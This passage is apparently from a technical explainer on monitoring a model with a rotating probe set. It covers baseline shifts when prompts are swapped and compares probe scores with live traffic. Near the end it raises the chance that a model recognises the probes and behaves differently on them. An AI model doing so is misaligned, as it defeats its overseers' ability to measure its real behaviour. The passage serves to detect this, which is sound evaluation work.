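The company could also replace some prompts regularly so that the set doesn't become familiar, but this can shift the baseline. In the earlier example with 150 easy prompts and 50 hard ones, exchanging 20 prompts at random would typically move the average by about one point, more than three times the allowance at k = 0.1. The company would have to run the old and new prompts together for a while to measure the difference. If it also scores a sample of live traffic, it can check whether the gap in scores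 between real conversations and probes changes after an update. A growing gap could mean that the model recognises the probes, but usage drift could also cause it.
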